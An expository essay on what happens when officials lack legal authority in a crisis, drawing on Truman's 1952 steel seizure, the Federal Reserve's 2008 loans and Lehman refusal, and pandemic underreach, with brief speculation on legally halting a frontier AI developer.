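# When governments lack the legal power to act in a crisis: finance, pandemics and AI developers

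## What it means for a government to lack legal authority

A government lacks legal authority to take a step when no constitution or statute empowers the official who wants to take it. Legal authority belongs to a particular official or body, so a legislature may be free to do something that a president, a finance minister or a central bank may not. Outside a crisis, this matters little because officials can ask for a new law and wait, but in a fast-moving crisis they may have only a weekend to act. Some officials have then refused to act, some have interpreted an old statute broadly to cover a new problem, and some have gone to the legislature. The best-known cases involve bank failures and epidemics. The same problem would arise if a government ever needed a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to stop work at once.

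Government officials may, broadly, do only what the law permits, whereas private citizens may do anything it does not forbid. The American Constitution gives the President a short list of powers, including command of the armed forces and execution of the laws. Almost all other powers come from statutes, and an agency such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has only the powers Congress gave it by statute. Some of these are emergency powers, which can be used only when a specified kind of emergency exists or when somebody declares one.

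### Four situations that sound alike

Suppose a chemical plant is leaking and a minister wants it shut. She may have no power to shut it, because no statute lets anyone close a working plant. Her power may be ambiguous, because the law lets her take "necessary measures" for public safety and her lawyers disagree about whether that includes closing a plant. She may have a power whose conditions have not been met, because an inspector must first certify the danger and has not arrived. Or she may have a power she could use now but be unwilling to use it, because two thousand people work at the plant.

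In each of these cases the minister can say publicly that she has no power to act, but this is plainly true only when no statute lets anyone close the plant. The remedies also differ. If the power does not exist, the government needs new legislation. If the statute is ambiguous, it needs a court ruling, a clarifying amendment, or perhaps just a bolder lawyer. If the statute's conditions have not been met, it needs a faster inspector. If the minister would rather leave the plant open, no new law will help.

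The boundaries also shift with what officials want to do. A minister has a reason to read an ambiguous statute narrowly if they dislike closing the plant, and broadly if they are desperate to close it. The broad reading may become an improvised legal theory, a new reading of an existing law that officials adopt mid-crisis to justify a step nobody had used it for before.

The kind of power the official lacks also matters. The government could pay the plant's owner to stop, demand his maintenance records, order him to fit a new valve, or forbid him to run the plant at all. These are powers to spend or lend, to obtain information, to command and to prohibit, and statutes usually grant them separately. A central bank that can lend billions to a failing firm typically cannot order a healthy one to buy it. Spending and lending require money that the legislature has made available, but recipients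 usually welcome it. Commands and prohibitions can cost the government little, but the people subject to them are likely to mount a legal challenge from the start.

### Testing whether the law was what stopped them

A legal limit is a binding constraint when officials would have acted differently if the law had clearly allowed them to, with the money, the politics and their own forecasts unchanged. If they would have refused the rescue or left the plant open anyway, they did lack the authority, but this was not a binding constraint. Most of the long dispute over the Federal Reserve's refusal to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 is about whether the Fed would have saved the bank if the law had clearly allowed it.

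Records are the only way to judge whether a lack of legal power stopped a government from acting, and some are better evidence than others. A legal memorandum is strong evidence if it reached the decision-maker before the decision and concluded that the government lacked the power. It is also strong evidence if nobody asked the lawyers, because then the law probably did not decide the matter. Minutes show whether the legal problem came up before or after the discussion had turned against acting. A draft order that was ready for signature but withdrawn on legal advice shows what officials would have done with a clear power. Later testimony is the weakest evidence, because it is more comfortable for officials to tell a committee that they lacked the power than to admit they chose not to act.

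### Who can stop an official, and how fast

An agency's own lawyers are the first who can block a step. They can do so within hours, and outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed it. In the American executive branch, a contested question can go up to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of Justice Department lawyers whose opinions agencies treat as binding. The office can answer in days, sometimes overnight. The next to decide are the counterparties, the firms that must sign the loan or obey the order. A bank may decline a deal if its own counsel doubts that the deal is valid, and a company may refuse an order, or comply under protest and sue.

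Courts can rule on an urgent request within a day, sometimes within hours, but a final judgment often takes months or years. They also need somebody to bring a case, and that person must have standing, which means having suffered an injury the court can remedy. The owner of a closed plant clearly has standing, but a taxpayer who thinks an emergency loan is unlawful generally has none in the federal courts, because the taxpayer's loss is too small and too widely shared. Some disputed acts never reach a judge. In *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills*, Hechler (2003), a former aide to President Harry Truman, recalls that Truman sent troops to Europe in 1951 over the objections of senators who wanted a vote first. Nobody challenged that decision in court, and Truman prevailed.

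A plaintiff with standing usually seeks an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an action. A temporary restraining order is an injunction that lasts only days, while a preliminary injunction lasts until the court has decided the whole case. Before granting either, an American judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff faces harm that money could not repair later, which side would suffer greater hardship, and whether the order would serve the public interest. A higher court can suspend the order with a stay, which lets the government carry on as before.

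The legislature generally comes last, at least when the answer is yes. It can refuse a request in an afternoon.

### The steel mills, 1952

In the spring of 1952, American troops were fighting in Korea, and the United Steelworkers had been working without a contract since the end of December. The union was willing to accept a raise proposed by a federal wage board, but the steel companies refused to grant it unless they could charge $12 a ton more for steel. The union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. At 10:30 p.m. on 8 April, President Truman announced on radio and television that the Secretary of Commerce would take possession of the mills and keep them running.

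Truman chose not to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a President appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952), he gave two reasons. The board would need a week or two to report, with the mills shut in the meantime, and the union had already voluntarily postponed its strike for 99 days. The second reason is fair, but the first is weaker because Truman could have appointed the board of inquiry in late March, while talks over the wage board's terms were failing. He had also vetoed Taft-Hartley when Congress passed it. Korman, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the case, writes that Truman and his staff never seriously considered using the Act. That may go slightly too far, since the Truman Library lists a memorandum on whether to invoke it.

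All four situations were present that evening. The President had a power under Taft-Hartley that he did not want to use. Two other statutes allowed seizure, but their conditions had not been met. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948 the President could take over a plant that failed to fill a government order for defence goods, but the government had placed no such orders with the mills. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the national defence, had a seizure procedure that the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". No statute allowed the President to seize plants simply to prevent a strike; Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The President could still claim inherent power under the Constitution, but on 8 April that claim was ambiguous. Presidents had seized private businesses before. In 1944 soldiers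 with rifles took over the Chicago headquarters of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company, on Franklin Roosevelt's order. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* opens with that episode.

Truman was confident that he had the legal power to order the seizure. According to Korman, he told his aides that a President had "the power to keep the country from going to hell", and Chief Justice Frederick Vinson had privately advised him that the seizure would probably stand. So the quickest checks did not stop him. The companies, as counterparties, obeyed under protest, and their lawyers were at a judge's front door within an hour of the broadcast.

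| Date in 1952 | Event | Days after the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Truman orders the seizure | 0 |
| 9 April | A federal judge refuses a temporary restraining order | 1 |
| 30 April | Another judge, David Pine, issues a preliminary injunction; an appeals court stays it the same day | 22 |
| 3 May | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 25 |
| 2 June | The Supreme Court rules against Truman; the strike begins | 55 |
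| 24 July | The strike ends | 107 |

Because the injunction of 30 April was stayed, the government held the companies' mills for the full 55 days. But the litigation affected negotiations before the seizure ended. On 3 May the two sides had agreed on terms in principle at the White House when they learned that the Supreme Court had taken the case and barred the government from granting a wage increase in the meantime. The companies had feared such an increase, and according to Korman, they then stopped making concessions.

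In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel companies clearly had standing, because the government had taken their property. The dispute over the injunction was about whether they faced irreparable harm. The government argued that they could collect compensation later if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Hugo Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on any right to compensation for an unlawful taking, and that the damage to a going business would be hard to measure anyway. On the constitutional question, he held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Six justices agreed on the result and three dissented. Justice William Douglas added that a seizure obliges the government to pay the owner and only Congress can raise the funds, so only Congress can authorise a seizure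 or make one lawful afterwards. He also wrote that the emergency "did not create power".

Courts and lawyers have relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, a former Attorney General under Roosevelt. He sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject.

1. Where Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the President's authority is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
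2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President has only his own constitutional powers and works in "a zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. Where the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

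Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had laid down procedures for obtaining supplies and protecting the economy, and Truman had used none of them. An emergency law can therefore leave a President who has not met its conditions with less power than he would have had without it. Justice Tom Clark, who had been Truman's Attorney General, came close to saying this. He wrote that the President must follow any procedure Congress has prescribed for the crisis, and that otherwise his power to act depends on how grave the crisis is. On that reasoning, Clark might well have voted for Truman if Congress had never legislated on the subject.

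Truman's lack of authority to seize the steel mills did not constrain him until 2 June, but from then on it almost certainly did. He had been running the mills for eight weeks and returned them that day. On 10 June he asked Congress for a seizure law, telling members, in the text at the Truman Library (1952), "The Congress can choose either of these two courses. I cannot." The Senate rejected the proposal shortly afterwards, 47 to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to request that he use Taft-Hartley. Truman had just described Taft-Hartley to Congress as unfair and quite possibly ineffective, since an injunction had failed to reopen the coal mines in 1950, and he did not use it. The 53-day shutdown that followed therefore resulted both from his lack of power to seize the mills and from his refusal to use Taft-Hartley. The surviving evidence does not show how much steel an injunction would have produced.

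Meanwhile officials prepared to use the Selective Service Act. On 12 June the government began ordering steel directly from the mills, so that a failure to deliver would meet the Act's condition for a lawful seizure. By mid-July newspapers expected Truman to use the Act within days. The Delaware Gazette credits the threat of seizure with ending the strike, though by then the government had also offered the companies a higher price for steel, and some of the smaller firms had already settled.

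## Three views of how far law limits governments in a crisis

Truman gave back the steel mills because a court ruled that no law let him keep them. Scholars and former officials disagree about how often the law stops a government in this way. Some, including the lawyers who advised the American government in 2008, think that a lack of legal power regularly stops officials from acting, and that legislatures should grant the powers before anyone needs them. Others think that officials nearly always find a statute that allows them to act, and that politics rather than law holds them back. A third group accepts that legal limits sometimes block a useful step, but would keep the limits because of what officials might do without them.

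### Law stops officials

Scott Alvarez, Thomas Baxter and Robert Hoyt were the general counsels of the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury during the financial crisis. Their paper, *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018), describes how few powers the law gave the government when the crisis began. The President could close every bank in the country but had no other special power for a financial emergency. The Securities and Exchange Commission could halt trading in shares but could not lend to a failing broker. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, could take over a failing bank and wind it up in an orderly way, but not an insurer or an investment bank. No agency could buy bad assets or put capital into a troubled firm, as the British, Swiss and French governments could. Until October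 2008, the only tool for firms that were not banks was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows the Fed to make them emergency loans. The Fed had to obtain security or a guarantee for each loan.

A central bank can physically send money without a statute behind it, but somebody has to draft the loan and a lawyer has to say which law allows it. On the morning of Friday, 14 March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns needed cash to get through the day. Section 13(3) required the votes of five members of the Fed's seven-member Board. Two seats were vacant, and one of the five sitting governors was travelling and out of reach. The remaining four could approve the loan only because Congress, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had let the available members act by unanimous vote when a matter could not wait. This is good evidence for the lawyers' view, because a requirement of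 five votes is very hard to read as four. Without the newer provision, the governors would have had to delay the loan or knowingly break the statute.

Officials may also fear the consequences of acting. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for a federal official to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, though prosecutions under it are practically unknown. Alvarez and colleagues describe nobody who held back for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit, but they do describe agencies losing powers. In September 2008 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, created in 1934 mainly for currency operations, to guarantee money market funds. Two weeks later Congress let that guarantee continue but banned any repeat. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, ended the Fed's power to lend to a single failing firm and required the FDIC to get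 the consent of Congress before guaranteeing bank debt again. An agency that expects to need its powers in the next crisis therefore has a reason to use them carefully, though this risk did not stop the agencies from using theirs in 2008.

The behaviour of counterparties supports this view more firmly, because it does not depend on any official's conscience. A run stops when creditors believe somebody will pay them. If a court might void the promise, or if no money backs it, they will keep withdrawing. Alvarez and colleagues think the money fund guarantee would have failed without "a credible backstop of funding", and the Exchange Stabilization Fund was the only money the Treasury could pledge.

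They conclude that Congress should write broad emergency powers before a crisis. Powers added during a crisis usually come too late to prevent the damage, and powers written narrowly for the last crisis may not fit the next one. They suggest "a wide and mighty arsenal", with rules to confine it to real emergencies.

The weakness of this account is that its authors are defending their own legal advice, ten years later. They say that everything the government did was lawful, and that the big thing it failed to do, rescuing Lehman Brothers, was legally impossible. That is suspiciously convenient, and the economist Laurence Ball, among others, disputes the claim about Lehman. Some of the approvals also took considerable ingenuity. The Fed wanted to lend against companies' unsecured debt, which seemed to lack the security that section 13(3) required. So its lawyers had the companies pay a special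 premium into a pool that would cover defaults, and treated the pool as a kind of guarantee. Such inventive lawyers might also have found a legal basis for other actions if their clients had wanted it enough.

### Officials find authority when they want it

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think that officials' wishes usually decide what a government does in a crisis. They compared the American responses to the 2001 attacks and the financial crisis in a 2009 article, *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, and developed the argument further in a book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010).

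Posner and Vermeule start from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar period who later joined the Nazi party. As Criddle (2010) summarises it in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Schmitt's best-known claim is that legal rules cannot bind a ruler in an emergency because nobody can foresee what the emergency will look like. Posner and Vermeule rely more on the humbler point that legislatures and courts "come too late". They contrast this with what they call the Madisonian view, after James Madison, in which Congress deliberates and the executive then acts within the limits Congress has set.

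Before a crisis, members of a legislature gain little by pushing a law about a disaster that may never come. Once a crisis starts, several hundred legislators divided into committees and two chambers cannot manage it from day to day. So officials begin with the old statutes they have. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 the Fed rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 law that allowed only loans. The deal gave the government 79.9 per cent of the company's shares, and Posner and Vermeule regard it as a purchase in the form of a loan. After the 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration targeted al-Qaeda's money partly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress had passed in 1977 to restrict presidents. The act lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency.

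The executive then asks Congress for more authority. In Posner and Vermeule's phrase, it asks to take three steps forward and gets two. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for authority to spend about $700 billion on mortgage-related assets without court review. The House voted the plan down on 29 September, and share prices plunged. On 3 October Bush signed a revised version that added limited court review and some rather weak oversight bodies. It also let the Treasury buy almost any financial instrument, which was more than the Treasury had requested.

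Officials' use of the new law supports Posner and Vermeule better than the bargaining over it does. The White House asked Congress for a separate law to rescue the car makers, but Congress did not pass one. The Treasury then used the October law to rescue them. That law defined a "financial institution" as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, insurers and the like, and the Treasury read this to cover the car makers, which also offered credit. Posner and Vermeule think this reading was reasonable. They are less sure about the FDIC's reading in 2009 of a statute that limited its exposure to $30 billion. The agency decided that the limit allowed it to insure up to $850 billion, on the theory that it could always recover its losses by raising the fees it charges banks.

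Courts could reject such readings, but Posner and Vermeule expect them to do little until the danger has passed. By the time a court rules, the emergency measure has worked or failed. Judges also know less than officials do, and they fear being blamed if they block a measure and disaster follows. After the 2001 attacks, the Supreme Court did not decide a case about the President's authority over counterterrorism until 2004, when it largely accepted the detention of alleged enemy combatants. It ruled against the administration in 2006 and 2008, when Bush had lost much of his credibility, but neither ruling ordered anyone's release.

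Posner and Vermeule think that popularity, rather than law, explains why the Bush administration was bolder in 2001 than in 2008. After the attacks, Bush's approval rating rose above 80 per cent, and his administration defied statutes on surveillance and torture and claimed power directly from the Constitution. His rating was in the thirties just before the financial crisis, during which his administration made no constitutional claims. They conclude that differences in the law cannot fully explain this contrast. In both crises the administration stretched statutes and asked Congress for some authority that it could plausibly have claimed it already had.

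Their comparison tests how Congress responds once the executive has asked it to act, which is slightly different from whether law stops officials. They say their view would have been refuted if Congress had rejected the bailout outright, run the purchases through its own committees, or answered the 2001 attacks with a law that restricted the President. A general counsel could repeatedly tell a Treasury Secretary that the law doesn't allow an action without any of these things happening.

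Posner and Vermeule also make concessions that fit the lawyers' account better than their own. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, "probably believed" that the Fed lacked the legal authority, money and political backing to handle the crisis by itself. Doubts about the legality of the AIG deal may have been one reason for the October law. If so, legal limits changed what officials did, because they had to go to Congress. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of *The Executive Unbound*, opens with a meeting in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on 25 September 2008, where the administration was trying to agree the bailout with congressional leaders. The House rejected it four days later. An executive that could always find authority in an old statute would not have needed that meeting. Posner and Vermeule can fairly answer that Congress gave way within about two weeks of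 receiving the proposal.

Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, two other law professors, studied the 2008 deals and found that the government sometimes stretched its authority but never truly broke the law. They seem to regard this as a sign that law still mattered. Posner and Vermeule accept the same facts but reply that improvising under vague old statutes is exactly what Schmitt had in mind. On that reading, stretching a statute supports their view, and breaking it would support their view even more. Only a refusal to act could count against it, which is why the cases in which officials said they could not act matter so much.

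### Officials who say they lack a power

A government that says the law prevents it from acting may have political reasons for saying so. Pozen and Scheppele (2020), in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, argue that lawyers worry so much about leaders who do too much in an emergency that they have neglected those who do too little. Pozen and Scheppele define executive underreach, roughly, as a national government's wilful failure to address a serious problem when it has the legal and practical means to do so. An official who can persuade the public that he had no power escapes much of the blame, so he has a motive to read his powers narrowly.

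The main examples come from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Donald Trump was slow to use the Defense Production Act for medical supplies, although his government used it routinely for other purchases. Yet in April 2020 he claimed that he could order the states to reopen, a power constitutional experts said he did not have. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro lost two health ministers in about a month and answered a question about the rising death toll with "So what?"

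Sweden also did less than its neighbours, since it imposed no lockdown, but Pozen and Scheppele call it a "good faith outlier". Its constitution limited what the government could order, but its health authorities took many other steps within those limits and explained them. The comparison suggests a way to tell a real legal limit from an excuse. Officials held back by the law will usually make full use of the lesser powers they do have. By that test, the Fed in 2008 looks more like Sweden than Brazil, because it was lending hundreds of billions of dollars under section 13(3) at about the time it said it could not save Lehman. But the test cannot show whether the Fed was unwilling to save Lehman in particular.

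Courts also offer little remedy for inaction. The owner of a closed plant can sue at once, but people harmed by a danger that the government left alone may not know that they were harmed. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. As a cautious lawyer will know, an official who is unsure of his powers is therefore less likely to end up in court if he does nothing.

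### Legality and legitimacy

The political scientist Philip Wallach takes a position between the crisis lawyers and Posner and Vermeule. His book *To the Edge* (2015) separates whether a step was legal, meaning that a statute allowed it, from whether it was legitimate, meaning that the public and its representatives accept that officials were entitled to take it. According to New Rambler Review's *Review of TO THE EDGE*, he agrees that officials in 2008 "cobbled together authorities where they could find them" and often thought about legitimacy only afterwards. But he does not think this made them all-powerful. No leader emerged, as Schmitt's theory might suggest one would, who claimed to speak for the whole people and to need no other authority.

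In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach accepts that people will probably come to regard successful improvisations, such as the use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, as legitimate. He objects to what he calls "adhocracy", a persistent failure to set out any clear principles for who would get help and why. He finds this understandable in March 2008, when the Fed was scrambling to save Bear Stearns and Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". He is less forgiving about the months that followed.

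If Wallach is right, officials who rely on a strained legal theory can take the step they want but lose public trust later, unless the step succeeds so well that nobody holds the theory against them. This would explain why Congress took powers away from the Fed and the Treasury after rescues that, by the crisis lawyers' account, had largely worked. Posner and Vermeule also distinguish legality from legitimacy, but they use the distinction to explain why courts give way. For them, a judge in an emergency may have the better legal argument and still lack the public standing to enforce it. Wallach's account allows that obeying the law can add to an official's own public standing, which would give the official a selfish reason to obey it.

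### Limits worth their cost

Even if the lawyers are right that law sometimes stops a useful step, a legislature should not necessarily remove the limit. An emergency power passes to whoever holds the office next, and the legislature cannot ensure that they will use it carefully. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree to fight the pandemic, and critics including Scheppele argued that Orbán had become the sole judge of his own law. While the harm from a missing power tends to be sudden and easy to see, an excessive power can do harm over many years, often to people whom the majority does not much care about.

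Courts can make this worse by approving what officials have done. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had defied a military order excluding Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson, whose opinion in the steel case became the most influential, dissented. He wrote that when a commander oversteps the Constitution, it is an incident, but if judges review and approve it, "that passing incident becomes the doctrine of the Constitution".

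The law professor Oren Gross built a model of emergency government around this danger. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he warned of a "strong probability" that emergency measures would "seep into the legal system" and outlast the crisis, a passage that Pozen and Scheppele quote. Improvised legal theories are especially likely to do so, because the next government can cite them. Gross would rather the official broke the law openly. An official who decides that a step is necessary but illegal takes it anyway, then tells the public what he did and why. The public, usually through the legislature, then decides whether to ratify it. If it does, the legislature may pass an act protecting him from lawsuits, or prosecutors may choose not to charge him. If it refuses, he may lose his office, have to pay damages or go to prison.

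Because the official cannot know the answer in advance, he has good reason to break the law only when he is convinced that he must. The hope is that the statute stays as it was, so that the next official meets the same limit. Abraham Lincoln took several steps early in the Civil War that were illegal or close to it, and Congress ratified them afterwards. But as Posner and Vermeule note, Congress also gave him large new powers, so the legal limits did not stay the same.

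The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus replies that a government must act within the law even in an emergency. He thinks Gross concedes far too much to Schmitt by letting the official decide when to act outside the law. A frightened public may also ratify almost anything an official does, and the threat of punishment would then deter very little.

In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal "black holes", where no law controls officials, from "grey holes", where some legal controls exist but are too weak to matter. He considers grey holes worse, because they make uncontrolled power look lawful, and because judges who pay "lip service to the rule of law" in an emergency carry the habit into ordinary cases. He wants legislatures to design review bodies that can work in an emergency, with access to secret evidence if necessary. He also wants judges to read emergency statutes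 on the assumption that the legislature meant to respect basic rights.

Posner and Vermeule use Dyzenhaus's terms but don't share his hopes. They predicted that court review under the October 2008 law would be a grey hole, because no judge could tell whether the Treasury had paid a fair price for assets that no longer had a market. They think some mixture of black and grey holes is inevitable and see little use in arguing over which is better. Their prediction is plausible for the pricing of bad mortgages, but it is less clear why it should hold when a judge only has to decide whether a statute lets an official close a factory.

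Gross's model runs into difficulty when a measure needs someone else's cooperation. A President can send troops or release money on his own authority and ask forgiveness later. But a bank's creditors have little reason to rely on a guarantee that the government has called illegal, since Congress may not ratify it. A company ordered to stop work can refuse or ask a judge for an injunction, and the official will already have admitted that the order is illegal. Dyzenhaus's approach avoids this problem, but it depends on legislatures building the right institutions before the emergency, which Posner and Vermeule say they have little reason to do.

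### Four questions that divide them

The lawyers' side would be helped by evidence that law had stopped a step officials really wanted, such as a legal memorandum written at the time, a withdrawn order, or officials using a new power as soon as they got it. Before 3 October 2008 the Treasury could not buy shares in banks, and on 14 October it announced that it would buy $250 billion worth. The timing suggests that the law had been holding the Treasury back in September, but this is far from certain, because the Treasury originally proposed to buy mortgage-related assets, and Posner and Vermeule think that it had not requested the power to buy shares and may not even have wanted it. Posner and Vermeule's case would be stronger if records showed that the lawyers changed their answer when the politics changed but the statute did not.

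A second dispute is about whether courts will uphold stretched powers when officials use them to give orders rather than money. Nearly all the improvised measures of 2008 were loans or guarantees, which the recipients welcomed. Alvarez and colleagues report that only the AIG rescue led to a legal challenge, in which some shareholders objected to the price the government had demanded. In *Starr International v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to demand the company's shares in return for a loan, but it awarded no damages. An appeals court threw out that claim in 2017 because the shareholders lacked standing, so the challenge failed without a final answer on the Fed's powers. The steel companies, by contrast, had won an injunction within weeks, though it did not immediately end the seizure. American courts also now apply the major questions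 doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Posner and Vermeule saw in 2009 that judges might use it against the Fed's reading of its 1932 powers. If courts strike down stretched orders during an emergency, that would support the lawyers' view of orders, even if they are wrong about loans, whereas rulings that come only after the danger has faded would fit Posner and Vermeule's prediction.

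The disagreement about AI developers is partly about statutes. Someone who accepts Posner and Vermeule's account will expect a determined President to find an old law that can stop a frontier developer, with IEEPA and the Defense Production Act as obvious places to look. Someone who accepts the lawyers' account will ask which words in those laws let an official halt a training run inside the United States. A court ruling on such an order would be the best evidence of which account is right. A company's quiet compliance would be weaker evidence, because the company might have obeyed to protect its government contracts or reputation, whatever its lawyers thought of the order. If officials drafted an order and then went to Congress because nobody could find a legal basis for it, that would support the lawyers' account.

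The last question is whether writing powers in advance helps. It did, in a small way, in the Bear Stearns vote, because the statute already provided for missing governors. But Posner and Vermeule point to the 1970s laws meant to regulate presidential emergencies in advance. Congress soon lost the will to enforce them, and IEEPA, which it meant as a restraint, became a source of power. Pozen and Scheppele's examples also suggest that a leader who does not want to act will leave even a well-written power unused. Gross and Dyzenhaus would ask what else officials did with the power once they had it. The most useful evidence would come from governments that faced the same threat at the same time under different laws, and *The Bound Executive* (2021) is one attempt to make this comparison using the pandemic. Such comparisons would favour the lawyers if governments with the clearest powers acted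 sooner than others that wanted to act just as soon.

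## Federal Reserve emergency lending and the refusal to rescue Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 after the Federal Reserve declined to rescue it. The next day, the Fed approved an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG. The same officials made both decisions under the same statute, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Since October 2008 they have maintained that the statute permitted a loan to AIG but not to Lehman. Their critics reply that the law left both decisions to the Fed, and that officials raised the legal obstacle only after Lehman's failure had turned out badly. Two investigations with subpoena powers collected the emails and interviewed the participants, so outsiders can check the officials' claim against unusually good records.

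### What section 13(3) required in 2008

In July 1932, during the Depression, Congress enacted section 13(3), which let the Fed lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation". According to Alvarez and colleagues, the general counsels who advised the government in 2008, the Fed lent only about $1.5 million under the section in the 1930s, to borrowers who included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. It made no more such loans until March 2008.

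The Fed consists of a Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, and both had a role in approving loans under section 13(3). At least five members of the Board had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent". This condition concerned the economy rather than the borrower, and *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance* (Ball, 2018) notes that most economists think 2008 met it. The Reserve Bank making the loan then had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. This would have been easy to show for Lehman, which had almost no cash left by Friday, 12 September. The Fed also had to set the interest rate with a view to "accommodating commerce and business", and the Board could attach further restrictions.

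Until 1991, the section covered only loans for agricultural, industrial or commercial purposes, which would have excluded Lehman and other firms that traded securities. Congress dropped this requirement because the stock market crash of 1987 had shown that the Fed might need to lend to such firms. By 2008, therefore, an investment bank was clearly an eligible borrower.

The dispute is about the remaining condition, which required a loan to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of the Federal reserve bank". An endorsement is someone else's promise to pay if the borrower does not. The usual alternative is collateral, assets that the lender can sell if the borrower defaults. In 1932 the section required both, but Congress amended it in 1935 so that either was enough. Congress did not specify how much collateral a loan needed.

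Alvarez and colleagues argue that section 13(3) required the Reserve Bank to reasonably expect full repayment. The section authorised credit, and money the lender does not expect to get back is at least partly a gift. Congress also gave this power to a central bank, which as a regulator had long criticised ordinary banks for lending without a reasonable belief that the borrower would repay. This reading is sensible, but the history only partly supports it. An earlier proposal would have given the same power to another agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured. Section 13(3) omitted those words and left the matter to the Reserve Bank's judgment.

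### The loans to Bear Stearns and AIG

The Fed initially planned to avoid using section 13(3), its emergency lending power, for the loan to Bear Stearns on Friday, 14 March 2008. It would lend about $13 billion to JPMorgan Chase's bank under its ordinary powers, and the bank would pass the money on to Bear. But all the collateral belonged to Bear, and JPMorgan would owe nothing if Bear failed to repay. The Board decided that the loan was really to Bear and that it had to invoke the emergency power, which required five votes that were hard to find. Fed lawyers could evidently choose the legally harder route when an easier one was available.

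JPMorgan then agreed to buy Bear but did not want some of its mortgage assets. To hold them, the Fed created Maiden Lane, a special purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists only to hold particular assets. The Fed lent Maiden Lane about $28.8 billion, and JPMorgan lent it $1 billion that would absorb the first losses. The Fed's lawyers considered the Fed's loan secured because the Fed could wait for prices to recover before selling the assets, while a private lender might have to sell during the panic. The Fed also negotiated a share of any profit.

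AIG told the New York Fed on 12 September that it needed between $13 billion and $18 billion. By the end of the weekend the figure had passed $75 billion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's decision in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017). The officials said AIG could offer more security than Lehman because it owned several large, healthy insurance companies and could pledge their shares. The Fed also demanded 79.9 per cent of AIG itself, as part of the price of the loan rather than as collateral.

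| Borrower in 2008 | Fed credit | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, through JPMorgan | about $13 billion | Bear's own assets |
| Maiden Lane | $28.8 billion | Bear's mortgage assets, with JPMorgan taking the first $1 billion of losses |
| Lehman's parent company | none | the Fed considered it insufficient |
| Lehman's New York broker-dealer | $20 billion to $28 billion | the broker-dealer's securities |
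| AIG | up to $85 billion | AIG's assets, including shares in its insurers |
| Maiden Lane II | $19.5 billion | AIG's mortgage securities, with AIG taking the first $1 billion of losses |
| Maiden Lane III | $24.3 billion | securities that AIG had insured, with AIG taking the first $5 billion of losses |

The borrowers repaid all these loans with interest. Repayment does not prove that the loans were well secured when the Fed made them, since the markets might not have recovered.

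### The officials' explanation for Lehman

Barclays, a British bank, came close to buying Lehman on the weekend of 13 and 14 September. The purchase would have taken weeks to complete, and creditors would have kept withdrawing their money unless somebody guaranteed Lehman's debts in the meantime. JPMorgan had given such a guarantee for Bear, but Barclays could not give one without a shareholder vote. Alvarez and colleagues say the Fed then considered whether section 13(3) allowed it to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations or lend Lehman enough to keep operating. They concluded that the section allowed neither. Nobody was willing to endorse a loan, the guarantee would have been unlimited, and other firms that had inspected Lehman's accounts that weekend had reported large hidden losses.

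Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, put this more strongly in September 2010. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, that the only way to save Lehman "would have been by breaking the law", and that he was not sure he would accept the consequences of doing so.

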